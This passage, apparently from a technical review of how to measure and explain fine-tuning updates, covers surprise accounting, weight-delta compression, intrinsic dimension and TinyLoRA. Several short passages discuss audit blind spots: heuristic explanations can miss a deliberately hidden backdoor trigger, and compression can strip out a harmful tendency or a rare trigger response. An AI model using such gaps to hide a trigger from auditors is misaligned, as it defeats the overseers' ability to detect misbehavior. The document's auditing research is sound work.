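The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the compact proofs project but does not expect provable guarantees to work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the project's paper, argues that the notion of proof is too strict. A proof must allow for every way parts of the network might interact, including those incidental to the behavior being explained. In effect, it has to show that these incidental interactions have no harmful structure, and proving a lack of structure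 is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although almost everyone expects it.

The center's alternative is the heuristic explanation, a best guess based on the structure people have pointed out so far, assuming by default that there is no other. For π, this means treating the digits as random and estimating that each appears one tenth of the time. If someone later finds a pattern, the estimate changes. Researchers who study circuits already reason this way. When they find that one neuron detects curves and feeds another, they assume that no undiscovered neuron cancels the signal.

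The center also produced a heuristic explanation of the number-finding network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did. However, a heuristic estimate can be wrong, and an auditor could be misled by one that misses a deliberately hidden trigger, since nobody has pointed that structure out. The center expects to have to build explanations during training, partly to account for such backdoors.

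### Surprise accounting on a Boolean circuit

To score heuristic explanations, the Alignment Research Center asks how surprising a behavior remains once one has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

Both terms are measured in bits, as in the two-part MDL sum. The first counts the free choices in the explanation, meaning the things that had to turn out a certain way for it to hold but could have turned out otherwise. The second is small if the explanation makes the behavior likely.

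The center's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each a tree of seven AND or OR gates with NOT gates among them. A final gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every input.

With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could give TRUE or FALSE. The explanation takes zero bits and the behavior takes one bit per input, for a total of 256 bits.

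The explanation improves if it specifies that the final gate is an OR. This takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now has a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits. Unlike a proof, this explanation allows the circuit to output FALSE on a quarter of its inputs, but it removes more than half of the surprise.

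Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the first layer, exactly one of the two always has a NOT gate, and at later layers either both have one or neither does. The signals entering the first layer are therefore exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. The outputs of two corresponding gates remain opposites if one gate is an AND and the other is an OR, but the correlation disappears if both are the same type. If gate types are random, the correlation halves at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 at the OR gate.

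This makes it slightly less likely that both inputs to the OR gate are FALSE, so the chance that it outputs TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The pattern covers 15 pairs of connections at 1 bit each, so the explanation takes 16 bits, including 1 for the OR gate. The behavior now takes 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits to encode, for a total of about 107.17. Adding 15 bits to the explanation has therefore shortened the encoding of the behavior by barely more than 15 bits.

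The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. It covers seven pairs of gates and adds 7 bits to the explanation. The bottom half is now the negation of the top half, by De Morgan's laws (for example, "not both" means the same as "at least one is not"). One half must therefore be TRUE, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE. The explanation is 16 + 7 = 23 bits long and leaves no surprise.

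The successive scores were 256, 107.25, 107.17 and 23. A search that kept only clear improvements might have stopped at 107.25, because the pattern of NOT gates is almost useless until one also notices the pattern of ANDs and ORs. A step that barely improves the score can therefore lead to a much shorter explanation.

### When a lookup table is good enough

Only a fluke could improve on the 23-bit explanation, because the circuit's designer chose the top half at random and made the bottom half its negation. More generally, the center compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

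By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that seems to have no neat mechanism, provided no other explanation has lower total surprise. This may be the case when a network has memorized facts, so the most complete explanation possible can still be a very long list.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how hard the standard is to meet. The smallest network discussed has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. The center's explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 bits for comparisons between coefficients, and about 22 bits for two pairs of coefficients that are almost exactly equal. The total, about 40 bits, plausibly matches the optimization that training applied, so the center considers the network fully understood.

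The researchers more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do and built a more accurate network by hand, but could not use this knowledge to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. At 32 bits per parameter, the network takes up 13,824 bits, so its size is clearly not the difficulty. Checking each case separately, as with the 10-parameter network, would not help, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would take far more bits than the weights.

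### Whether explanations can be found

A short explanation is useful only if it can be found in a reasonable time. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out the center's argument that the search is feasible. The center hopes that explaining a behavior never takes more parameters than the model has, in which case an exhaustive search for the explanation should take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model. Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument has to hold for each step. Given a good explanation of the current model, the revision needed after a step must be no larger than the change to the model. The center considers it plausible that the argument would extend to gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

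The center then gives a counterexample to its own premise. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some patterns, such as the glider, travel across the grid and create correlations between distant places. Explaining one of these correlations might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits than the rules. In principle, an explanation can be arbitrarily longer than the rules.

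The repaired claim is about how much computation the search takes. A pattern can produce a noticeable correlation only if it often arises by chance in the simulation. A search that uses as much computation as the simulation uses on random cells should therefore find the pattern about as quickly as the simulation produces it. The center conjectures that the computation needed to find an explanation is bounded by the computation needed to find the model and run it. It had not found a clear counterexample or a strong argument that this holds in the worst case.

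The example also shows that a shorter description can require more search. A short program could simulate random grids and print the first pattern that travels, so the pattern need not be complex in Kolmogorov's sense, but the program would have to do the search. A lookup table filled in by running the network on every input is a long explanation that is easy to find. An explanation can also be short and practically impossible to find, like the secret seed of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator.

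*Competing with sampling* calls the current form of the conjecture the matching sampling principle. It separates the question of whether an explanation exists from the question of whether it can be found. Under the conjecture, every network with parameters θ has an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of the parameters, |π| ≤ O(|θ|). Given π, an algorithm should deduce the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computing budget. The algorithm must do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that π cannot simply state the answer. The center justifies the length limit by arguing that structure much larger than the object containing it would be an "outrageous coincidence".

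In a stronger version, some algorithm that observes the training can also find π in time proportional to the training time. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations exist but puts the odds that finding them is tractable at "less than 50-50".

The evidence so far comes mostly from untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the operations. It needed no explanation as input because random weights have no special structure. The center expects that for trained networks, which do have such structure, the algorithm would need "advice" that changes with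 every training step.

Even if the conjecture is true, a person may be unable to understand the resulting explanation. The center allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network, since an algorithm would use it.

### From whole models to updates

None of these proposals gives a separate score for explaining an update, so what follows is inference. Knowing that an update is small seems to help little in proving what it does. Suppose a rank-1 update changes one layer's output by b(a·x), and each of the 30 layers after it can at most double a difference. In the worst case, the change grows by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion. A proof that the update hardly affects ordinary inputs would therefore need either a·x to be almost exactly zero on all of them or detailed knowledge of the later layers. So an update can have a very short description and still lack a short, useful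 proof about its effects.

Surprise accounting is more favorable to updates, but only when someone has already explained the base model. Suppose "fine-tuning" the Boolean circuit replaces its final OR gate with an AND. The circuit now always outputs FALSE, because its two halves always disagree. For someone who already knows that one half negates the other, the new gate explains this completely, and the total surprise is 1 bit. For someone who knows only that the final gate is now an AND, the total is 107.25 bits, since an AND gate with random inputs outputs FALSE only three quarters of the time.

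The center's standard for full understanding also applies to fine-tuning. The center notes that the number of bits in a model's weights is an upper limit on the optimization used to select them. For a rank-1 adapter on one large matrix, that limit is 131,072 bits. An explanation of the update with more total surprise than this would fall short of full understanding, however complicated the effects in later layers. Effects that follow from the adapter and an existing explanation of the base model would add no surprise, although the computation that derives them would still add to the length of a proof.

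The stepwise version of the tractability argument fits fine-tuning especially well. Each training step on such an adapter changes at most 8,192 numbers, so each revision of the explanation should be about that small. But the argument assumes a good explanation of the base model to start from, which nobody has for large language models. It also assumes that someone can follow the training as it happens or repeat it from the recipe. An auditor who receives only the two sets of weights would have to search for an explanation without the intermediate steps, and the conjecture gives no bound on how long this would take.

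## Compressing a finished update

An auditor who has only the two sets of weights can subtract one from the other and try to compress the difference. Engineers already do this to save storage when they run many fine-tuned versions of one base model. Unlike the complexities in the theorems, the size of the compressed file is something anyone can measure, and it concerns only the change.

### One bit per weight

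*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an early method, records only whether each weight went up or down, plus one number α for each matrix, so the compressed update is α · sign(ΔW). Setting α to the average size of the changes minimizes the squared error, and a short round of training then adjusts it. For Llama 2-7B, the compressed update took 1.24 gigabytes, against 13.48 for a full copy of the model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, the base model solved 13.6% of the problems, the fine-tuned chat model 22.7%, and the compressed version 20.2%. A low-rank approximation of about the same size solved 17.8% at best. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) refines the method by giving each row or column its own scale.

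One bit per weight is too few for models with much heavier fine-tuning. In *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), the average weight change in Llama 3.1 8B grew more than fourfold as the number of math training examples rose from 100,000 to 14 million. On five heavily trained models, one-bit coding reduced performance by an average of 56%. A low-rank approximation with twice as many bits reduced it by 36%. Combining one bit per weight with a low-rank approximation of the remaining error used the same number of bits as the low-rank approximation alone, but reduced performance by only 6%. These updates seem to combine a dense pattern of small changes with some strong directions, and a code that can represent only one of the two does badly.

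Li and colleagues attribute the failure of both older methods to the size of the changes, because these methods make larger absolute errors on larger updates. But doubling every change also doubles the error, so the error relative to the update stays the same. Size can explain the failure only if the model's behavior tolerates a roughly fixed amount of error, however large the update is.

### The behavioral rate

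David and colleagues measure compression by behavior. Let L₀ be the base model's loss on examples held out from training (its average prediction error), L_raw the loss with the uncompressed adapter, and L_r the loss with the adapter compressed to r bits per value. The retained gain is

Retain(r) = (L₀ − L_r) / (L₀ − L_raw).

If fine-tuning lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.60 and the compressed adapter gives 0.64, the retained gain is 0.36/0.40, or 90%. It is zero if the compressed adapter does nothing, and it can exceed 100% if compression improves the model. The behavioral rate is

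R*(τ) = the smallest r with Retain(r) ≥ τ,

and τ is usually 0.90. The rate is the size of the actual file, including everything needed to decode it, divided by the number of values in the uncompressed adapter. Each compressed adapter goes to disk and back into the base model before the test.

The experiments cover base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Most adapters have rank 16 and modify all the attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer. At one bit per value or more, the main codec (the encoding and decoding procedure) rounds each row of the two thin matrices, A and B, to a few evenly spaced levels. Below one bit, it first deletes some of the adapter's 16 rank directions, each a column of B with the matching row of A, and then codes the rest. For example, keeping half of the directions at one bit per value takes 0.52 bits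 per value overall, including the decoding information.

### When the smaller error does more damage

David and colleagues compared several codes for compressing one Mistral-7B adapter. Uncompressed, the adapter raised GSM8K accuracy by 61.5 percentage points. It kept 3% of that gain under one code and 86% under another. In the table, weight error is relative to the size of the adapter's values, and the gain is in accuracy rather than loss.

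| Code | Bits per value | Relative weight error | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, with an exact zero | 0.63 | 0.88 | 61% |
| Adaptive, may drop rows | 0.98 | 0.54 | 3% |
| Adaptive, keeps every row | 1.03 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Uniform, 1 bit | 1.02 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Uniform, 2 bits | 1.97 | 0.31 | 99% |
| Uniform, 4 bits | 3.39 | 0.11 | 101% |

The adaptive code allocates bits where they most reduce the weight error, so it drops rows with small values, some of which matter a great deal. Making it keep every row raises the error slightly but restores most of the gain. Even the crudest code, with an error of 0.88, keeps 61% of the gain.

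A standard approximation shows how this can happen. Let e be the compression error, i.e. the list of differences between the compressed adapter and the original. If the adapter sits at a minimum of the loss, small errors raise the loss by about

½ eᵀHe,

where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose an adapter has two values, with curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. An error of 0.1 in the first value costs ½ · 100 · 0.01 = 0.5. An error of 0.5 in the second costs ½ · 1 · 0.25 = 0.125. The second error is five times as large and does a quarter of the damage. Weight error is a reliable guide only if the curvature is the same in every direction that compression disturbs.

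Other measurements fit this account. Cutting precision in the last third of the layers did the most harm at a given budget, although the updates there were no larger than elsewhere. The formula's predictions came close to the measured damage above one bit per value, but below one bit, where the rates of most interest lie, they had the wrong size and even the wrong sign. That is unsurprising, since the formula assumes small errors and the errors at those rates are more than half as large as the values themselves.

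### Flat directions and the local learning coefficient

Some directions take no bits to encode. In a rank-1 adapter, for example, scaling b up and a down by the same factor leaves the update unchanged, so a code doesn't need to record how training split the size between them. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, build a theory of compression on such redundancy, which they call degeneracy.

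They start with the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁² and the second weight is free, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A code can give shorter names to larger regions, so naming a setting within ε of the minimum takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. Halving ε therefore adds about one bit in the first example and half a bit in the second.

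For a model with d weights and no redundancy, λ = d/2. A neural network's λ is smaller, so the network may be far more compressible than its number of weights suggests. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code for n data points is longer than a code based on the true distribution by λ log n plus smaller terms. A less formal argument extends this result to rounding weights, and gives about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

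They tested this on the Pythia family of language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, by rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the relationship between a checkpoint's compressibility and its estimated coefficient was nearly linear (R² = 0.98). However, the fits leave out some checkpoints, and nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, so the result only shows that two imperfect measurements agree.

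In the paper, degeneracy rather than curvature is the leading influence on description length. This is compatible with the ½ eᵀHe formula, because the coefficient describes how the number of bits grows as the tolerance approaches zero, while the formula uses curvature to compare particular errors of a given size. A perfectly flat direction also has zero curvature, so the formula already predicts that errors in that direction don't increase the loss. Neither theory strictly covers an adapter at half a bit per value. The experiments also concern whole models, so applying the coefficient to fine-tuning would mean estimating it for the update alone, with the base model held fixed.

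### The same data on different base models

R* depends on the base model, so it is not a measure of how much information the training data contain. David and colleagues trained seven base models on the same three datasets and found that even the ranking of the datasets by rate differed between models. Tagging figures in financial reports had the lowest rate on six of the models, but math had a lower rate on Qwen2.5-7B. Keeping 90% of the math gain took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model specialized in mathematics.

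The math specialist's smaller gain did not give it the shorter message. R* is the rate needed to keep 90% of whatever gain there was, and a small gain can be as hard to preserve as a large one. Across 24 training conditions on Mistral-7B, the size of the gain predicted R* poorly (correlation −0.31).

An adapter's file size is its rate in bits per value multiplied by its number of values. A rank-16 adapter on a matrix with m rows and n columns has 16(m + n) values. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with seven adapted matrices. Its main width is 3,584, its feed-forward width is 18,944, and two of the attention matrices have outputs of width 512. That makes 1,441,792 values per layer and about 40.4 million in total, which is consistent with the reported file sizes of 2.63 to 2.74 megabytes at 0.52 bits per value. At 0.41 bits per value, the adapter takes 16.6 million bits, or 2.1 megabytes, compared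 with 81 megabytes at 16 bits per value. This is similar in size to the illustrative training recipe with 6,000 examples, which took about 12 million bits.

Within one base model and one type of data, the rate depends on the content of the training set. It rose when David and colleagues increased the number of distinct math examples from 2,000 to 32,000 while keeping the amount of training fixed. It also tended to rise when the same number of examples came from more varied source problems. Training for 16 times as many steps on the same examples lowered it.

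A synthetic experiment separated the information in the training data from the number of bits needed to store what the model learned. The researchers taught models 128 arbitrary associations between items and labels, with 16 possible labels, and changed only the rule that generated the labels, so that the labels contained between 4 and 512 bits of information. Prequential coding, in which Bob repeats Alice's training, put the conditions in the right order and came within a factor of 1.1 to 3.5 of the true lengths. The behavioral rates did not follow such a simple order. A dataset that a few bits can specify may therefore produce an update that takes many bits to store, at least with these codecs.

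Predicting the rate before training, from the data and the base model, remains an open problem. David and colleagues computed the direction in which each example would push the base model, then summarized in one number how strong and varied these pushes were. The rank correlation between this number and the rates was 0.92 on Mistral-7B, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.59 on Qwen2.5-7B. When they tried it on new sets of models and data without changing the statistic, the correlations were −0.1, −0.4 and 0.1.

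### How far an update can shrink

Once training is over, a much simpler quantity tracks the rate. Multiply the whole update by a factor α between 0 and 1, and let α₉₀ be the smallest factor that still gives 90% of the gain. Rounding to one bit also shrinks an update along its original direction, by a factor

γ = ⟨Δ̂, Δ⟩ / ‖Δ‖²,

where Δ is the original update, Δ̂ its one-bit version, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. If the codec keeps a fraction p of the rank directions at one bit each, the result behaves roughly like the original update multiplied by pγ. The file takes about p bits per value. Keeping 90% of the gain requires pγ ≈ α₉₀, and therefore

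R*(0.90) ≈ α₉₀ / γ.

Suppose 30% of the update's strength is enough for 90% of the gain, and one-bit coding shrinks the update to 60% of its full strength. The codec can then delete half the directions, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The predicted rate is 0.5 bits per value.

The rule has no fitted coefficients, and estimating α₉₀ takes only five trial scales on 64 held-out examples. On 42 adapters from five base models that were not used to set the rule, its typical error was 0.068 bits per value. The best alternative was close, at 0.076, but the rule's advantage was larger on a broader archive of 58 adapters, where its error was 0.105 against 0.177. David and colleagues already knew all these rates when they formulated the rule, so they present it as a description of past results that still needs testing on new ones.

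Under this rule, a low behavioral rate may mainly reflect an update that is stronger than it needs to be. If training keeps pushing the update in the same direction after the behavior has stopped improving, α₉₀ falls and R* falls with it, although the behavior is no simpler than before. This would fit the finding that 16 times as many training steps lowered the rate but barely changed the gain.

### Compression that repairs a damaged model

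An update can also be so strong that shrinking it improves the model. David and colleagues produced such updates by training on 32,000 math questions with their correct final answers, but with each worked explanation taken from a different problem. On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut GSM8K accuracy from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter to 0.52 bits per value, without retraining, raised accuracy to 82.9%, above the base model and close to the 83.2% of an adapter trained on the proper explanations.

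Applying a fraction α of the update changes performance by about αs − ½α²c, where s is the initial rate of improvement and c measures how quickly that rate falls as α grows. With s = 1 and c = 4, performance peaks at α = 0.25. Any α between 0 and 0.5 beats the base model, but the full update, at α = 1, is worse than no update. The same can happen separately in each direction of the update.

To look for harmful directions, the researchers split the damaged updates into their 16 singular directions, ordered by strength, and tested every group of consecutive directions. On several models, the strongest directions hurt performance, a middle group helped, and the weakest had little effect. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, groups that included the strongest direction averaged 24.0% accuracy, just under the base model's 25.0%, while groups that began between the second and ninth directions averaged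 28.7% to 31.8%.

It would be tempting to conclude that compression works by filtering out the bad directions. The controls on Qwen2.5-7B count against so simple a reading:

| What remained of the damaged update | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 77.6% |
| Everything, full precision | 23.8% |
| Strongest direction removed | 30.9% |
| Strongest direction only, 16 bits | 42.8% |
| Strongest direction only, 1 bit | 83.2% |
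| Random rank-1 projection, 16 bits | 80.1% |
| Everything, 1 bit | 65.1% |

Removing the strongest direction barely helps, while keeping only that direction, at one bit, gives the best score in the table. The direction does harm mostly because it is too strong, since scaling down the full-precision version by a suitable factor recovers most of the lost accuracy. A random projection, chosen without regard to which directions are harmful, does nearly as well. Shrinkage does not explain the whole effect, because the one-bit version keeps a small advantage at equal size, and scaling the whole update down to the size of its strongest direction leaves accuracy at 23.9%.

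How well the repair works also varies by model. With uniform one-bit coding of every direction, accuracy on Mistral-7B rose only from 15.7% to 24.2%. On the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank-1, one-bit version recovered to 25.0%, well short of the 45.2% from clean training. Training a small adapter from the start is no substitute for compressing a larger one afterwards, because an adapter trained at rank 1 ended at about 60% after the same one-bit coding, while those trained at ranks 2 to 16 ended at 78% to 81%.

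The repaired adapter also seems to do better on harder math, where it kept 97% of the base model's accuracy while the clean adapter kept 44%. Part of this gap probably comes from answer format. On one multiple-choice math test the clean adapter scored 1.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must usually have failed to answer with a letter.

The experiment shows that compression can change the behavior an auditor is studying. A compressed adapter may keep 90% or more of its intended gain but lose a harmful tendency that the original has. Anyone who wants to explain misbehavior therefore needs to check that the compressed model still misbehaves.

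### What the strongest directions leave out

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. An update is spectrally compressible if a few of these pieces contain most of its energy. Those pieces may also contain most of its effect.

Kazakov, Javat and Cakir (*How Does SAM-3 Adapt?*, 2026) tested compressing a finished update on a model that outlines objects in images. On colon scans, a small number of directions captured much of the energy of the full fine-tuning update to the attention matrices. Performance improved as they rebuilt the update from more of its strongest directions, but never matched that of the fully fine-tuned model. They rebuilt only the attention matrices, so changes elsewhere in the network may account for some of the gap.

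A rank-8 LoRA adapter nevertheless scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning on the same scans, 0.865 against 0.860 on a measure of overlap with the correct outline. Among the matrices that Kazakov and colleagues compared, full fine-tuning put 95% of its energy into the part that draws the outlines, while LoRA put 98% into the part that processes the image. The adapter was therefore not a compressed copy of the full update. Two updates can give nearly the same results by changing different parts of a model, and an explanation of one would then be wrong about the other.

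Language models show a similar contrast. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular directions of whole weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to existing directions, spread so widely that the effective rank of the update stayed above 400 in RoBERTa, a small language model. LoRA often added strong new directions unlike any in the base model, which the researchers call intruder dimensions, but these became rare when LoRA's rank was high.

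Strength is again a poor guide to importance for the task. In one Llama 2-7B model trained on math, reducing the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% and undid a third of fine-tuning's damage to the model's general language ability. In another, with a lower-rank adapter, the same reduction lowered accuracy by 15%. Shuttleworth and colleagues found milder reductions much safer, so some of the intruder dimensions' strength is a side effect of training and some helps the model do the task.

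### A smaller black box

R* is an upper bound that depends on the codec. In the Mistral experiment, the uniform codes needed 1.97 bits per value to keep at least 90% of the accuracy gain, while LoRAQuant, a codec designed for adapters, kept 95% at 1.59 bits. A better code might need far fewer, and training an update to be tiny from the start can save many of those bits. A rate means little unless the decoder is fixed in advance and independent of the adapter, because otherwise a codec could store the finished adapter inside the decoder and send a single bit.

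The bound also covers only the average behavior on the test's examples, which are usually held out from the training task, so compression could remove the model's response to a rare trigger without affecting the rate.

Compressed to 0.41 bits per value, the math adapter for Qwen2.5-7B still takes up 16.6 million bits, nearly all of them signs of numbers in thin matrices. Like the training recipe, the file reproduces the behavior without explaining it. The compressed adapter may also use a different mechanism from the original, since updates with equal scores can act in different parts of the model. Only interventions on both models could settle whether it does.

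## Training with few free parameters and counting the bits learned

Training can also keep an update short from the start. Suppose training adjusts only d numbers, each stored in p bits, and a fixed rule turns them into changes across the whole model. A receiver who has the base model and the rule can then rebuild the fine-tuned model from d × p bits. If that model shows the desired behavior, the shortest sufficient update is at most d × p bits long. Compressing a finished adapter is a narrower task because the codec has to work from the one update that training found, while training with few parameters can settle on any update that produces the behavior.

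A failed attempt is harder to interpret. If training with ten numbers doesn't produce the behavior, it may have missed a good setting of those numbers, or a different rule might have succeeded.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied this idea to RoBERTa. They wrote the fine-tuned weights as

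θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the base model's weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a random matrix that training never changes. Each number in z moves the weights along one fixed random direction. The intrinsic dimension d₉₀ is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

RoBERTa-Large needed only 207 free parameters to learn to classify whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 to classify whether two questions are duplicates. At 16 bits each, 207 parameters take 3,312 bits. Both counts come from a variant of the method that also learns how strongly to change each layer. Without this learned scaling, the paraphrase task required 322 parameters. The true minimum is probably lower, since Aghajanyan and colleagues tried only one kind of random projection.

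The 90% target is relative to the final performance of full fine-tuning, which makes it easier to reach than 90% of the gain. If full fine-tuning raises accuracy from 68% to 90%, a model at 81% accuracy meets the target with only 59% of the improvement.

The number of free parameters needed depends heavily on the base model. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896 for each task. The researchers also trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured d₉₀ every 10,000 steps. For some tasks, they could not measure it at early checkpoints, because either full fine-tuning could not beat guessing the most common answer or the restricted training was unstable.

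### Ten to a hundred random parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for newer models. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The share of the gap closed follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters grows, and this pattern held across tasks, model families and sizes.

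The receiver can use a shared random seed to work out which parameters to change, so sending 100 values at 16 bits each plus a 64-bit seed takes 1,664 bits. An auditor would learn little from the locations of those parameters, since they were chosen at random and a different random choice might have worked as well.

### How TinyLoRA works

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trained parameters further with a method called TinyLoRA. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million parameters because it learns direction vectors whose length matches the model's width. TinyLoRA takes its directions from the base model instead of learning them.

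LoRA-XS, an earlier method, computes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix W and keeps the r strongest components. This gives r input directions (the columns of V), r output directions (the columns of U) and their strengths (the diagonal matrix Σ). LoRA-XS then trains only a small r by r matrix R, with the update ΔW = UΣRVᵀ. The update projects an activation onto the r input directions, mixes the r values this gives, and writes the result along the r output directions.

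TinyLoRA replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices P₁ to Pᵤ:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Training adjusts only the weights v₁ to vᵤ. In the main experiments r is 2, so each P is a 2 by 2 matrix. Suppose v₁ is the only trainable weight and equals 0.1, and the first column of P₁ is (0.5, 2). For an activation along the first input direction, the update strengthens the matrix's usual output by 5% and adds the second output direction at 20% of that direction's strength. The random entries of P₁ fix the ratio between these two effects, so training can only scale them together or reverse both signs.

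Several matrices can also share the same v. Without sharing, a model with 80 layers and seven adapted matrices per layer would need at least 560 parameters, one per matrix. If all the matrices share one number, the whole update has a single parameter, which sets how far the model moves along one fixed line.

### What 13 parameters achieved

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. The model wrote four solutions to each problem and received a reward for each correct final answer. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when they trained 13 parameters and to 95% when they trained 120. Training a single parameter raised accuracy by about 4%.

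Part of this gain may come from changes in how the model formats its answers rather than from better mathematics, since a model can lose many points on such a test through formatting. In a second set of experiments, the same model's GSM8K score before this training is given as 88.2%, a figure taken from other researchers' work. Training 13 parameters on a harder dataset raised that score by only 3.6 points, the same as full fine-tuning. The two baselines come from different test setups.

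Harder tests leave more room for improvement. The next table shows average accuracy on six math tests, including GSM8K and competition problems. It also shows the share of the full fine-tuning gain that small updates achieved.

| Base model | Untrained | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 48.0% | 29% with 16 parameters, 80% with 252 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 55.2% | 66% with 13, 87% with 196 |
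| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 59.5% | 29% with 196, 70% with 392 |

On the 7B instruction-tuned model, 13 parameters raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition, from 3.3% to 16.0%. Full fine-tuning reached 20.0%.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

Supervised training on worked solutions brought the same model to only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It worked best with at least a million parameters.

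Morris and colleagues attribute the contrast to the information in each method's training signal. A worked solution contains the writer's phrasing and layout as well as the reasoning, and the supervised loss weights every word equally. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit. With 7,500 problems, four solutions each and three passes through the data, the rewards carry at most 90,000 bits, all about whether the answers were right. Irrelevant features of the model's solutions don't correlate with the reward, so their effects tend to cancel.

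But the two methods also differ in their training text, since supervised training used solutions from the dataset and reinforcement learning used the model's own. The researchers acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently.

Later evidence suggests that this difference matters. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a large adapter by reinforcement learning and then used the resulting model as a teacher. A student with a TinyLoRA adapter wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), which is much more information than one reward per answer. On math problems, the student's rewards were 10% higher than those of a TinyLoRA model trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number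 of steps. A tiny adapter can therefore learn from feedback on every token, at least when the model trains on its own text.

### Dependence on the base model

Within the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned family, larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to reach 95% of full fine-tuning performance. Morris and colleagues expect that models with trillions of weights could be trained for many tasks by adjusting only a handful of parameters.

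Model family matters as well as size. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. This is possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. If so, a tiny update works partly by giving access to memorized material.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found a sharper dependence on size with supervised training. Fine-tuning on 29 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5B and 7B versions improved slightly or got worse, although their loss on held-out text fell. Training a rank-1 LoRA adapter also produced large gains at 32B, so the larger model's advantage does not come simply from having more parameters to train.

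The 7B model's failure is consistent with TinyLoRA's success on a model of that size because the training methods differ. A small update that fails under one method may succeed under another.

### Guarantees from short updates

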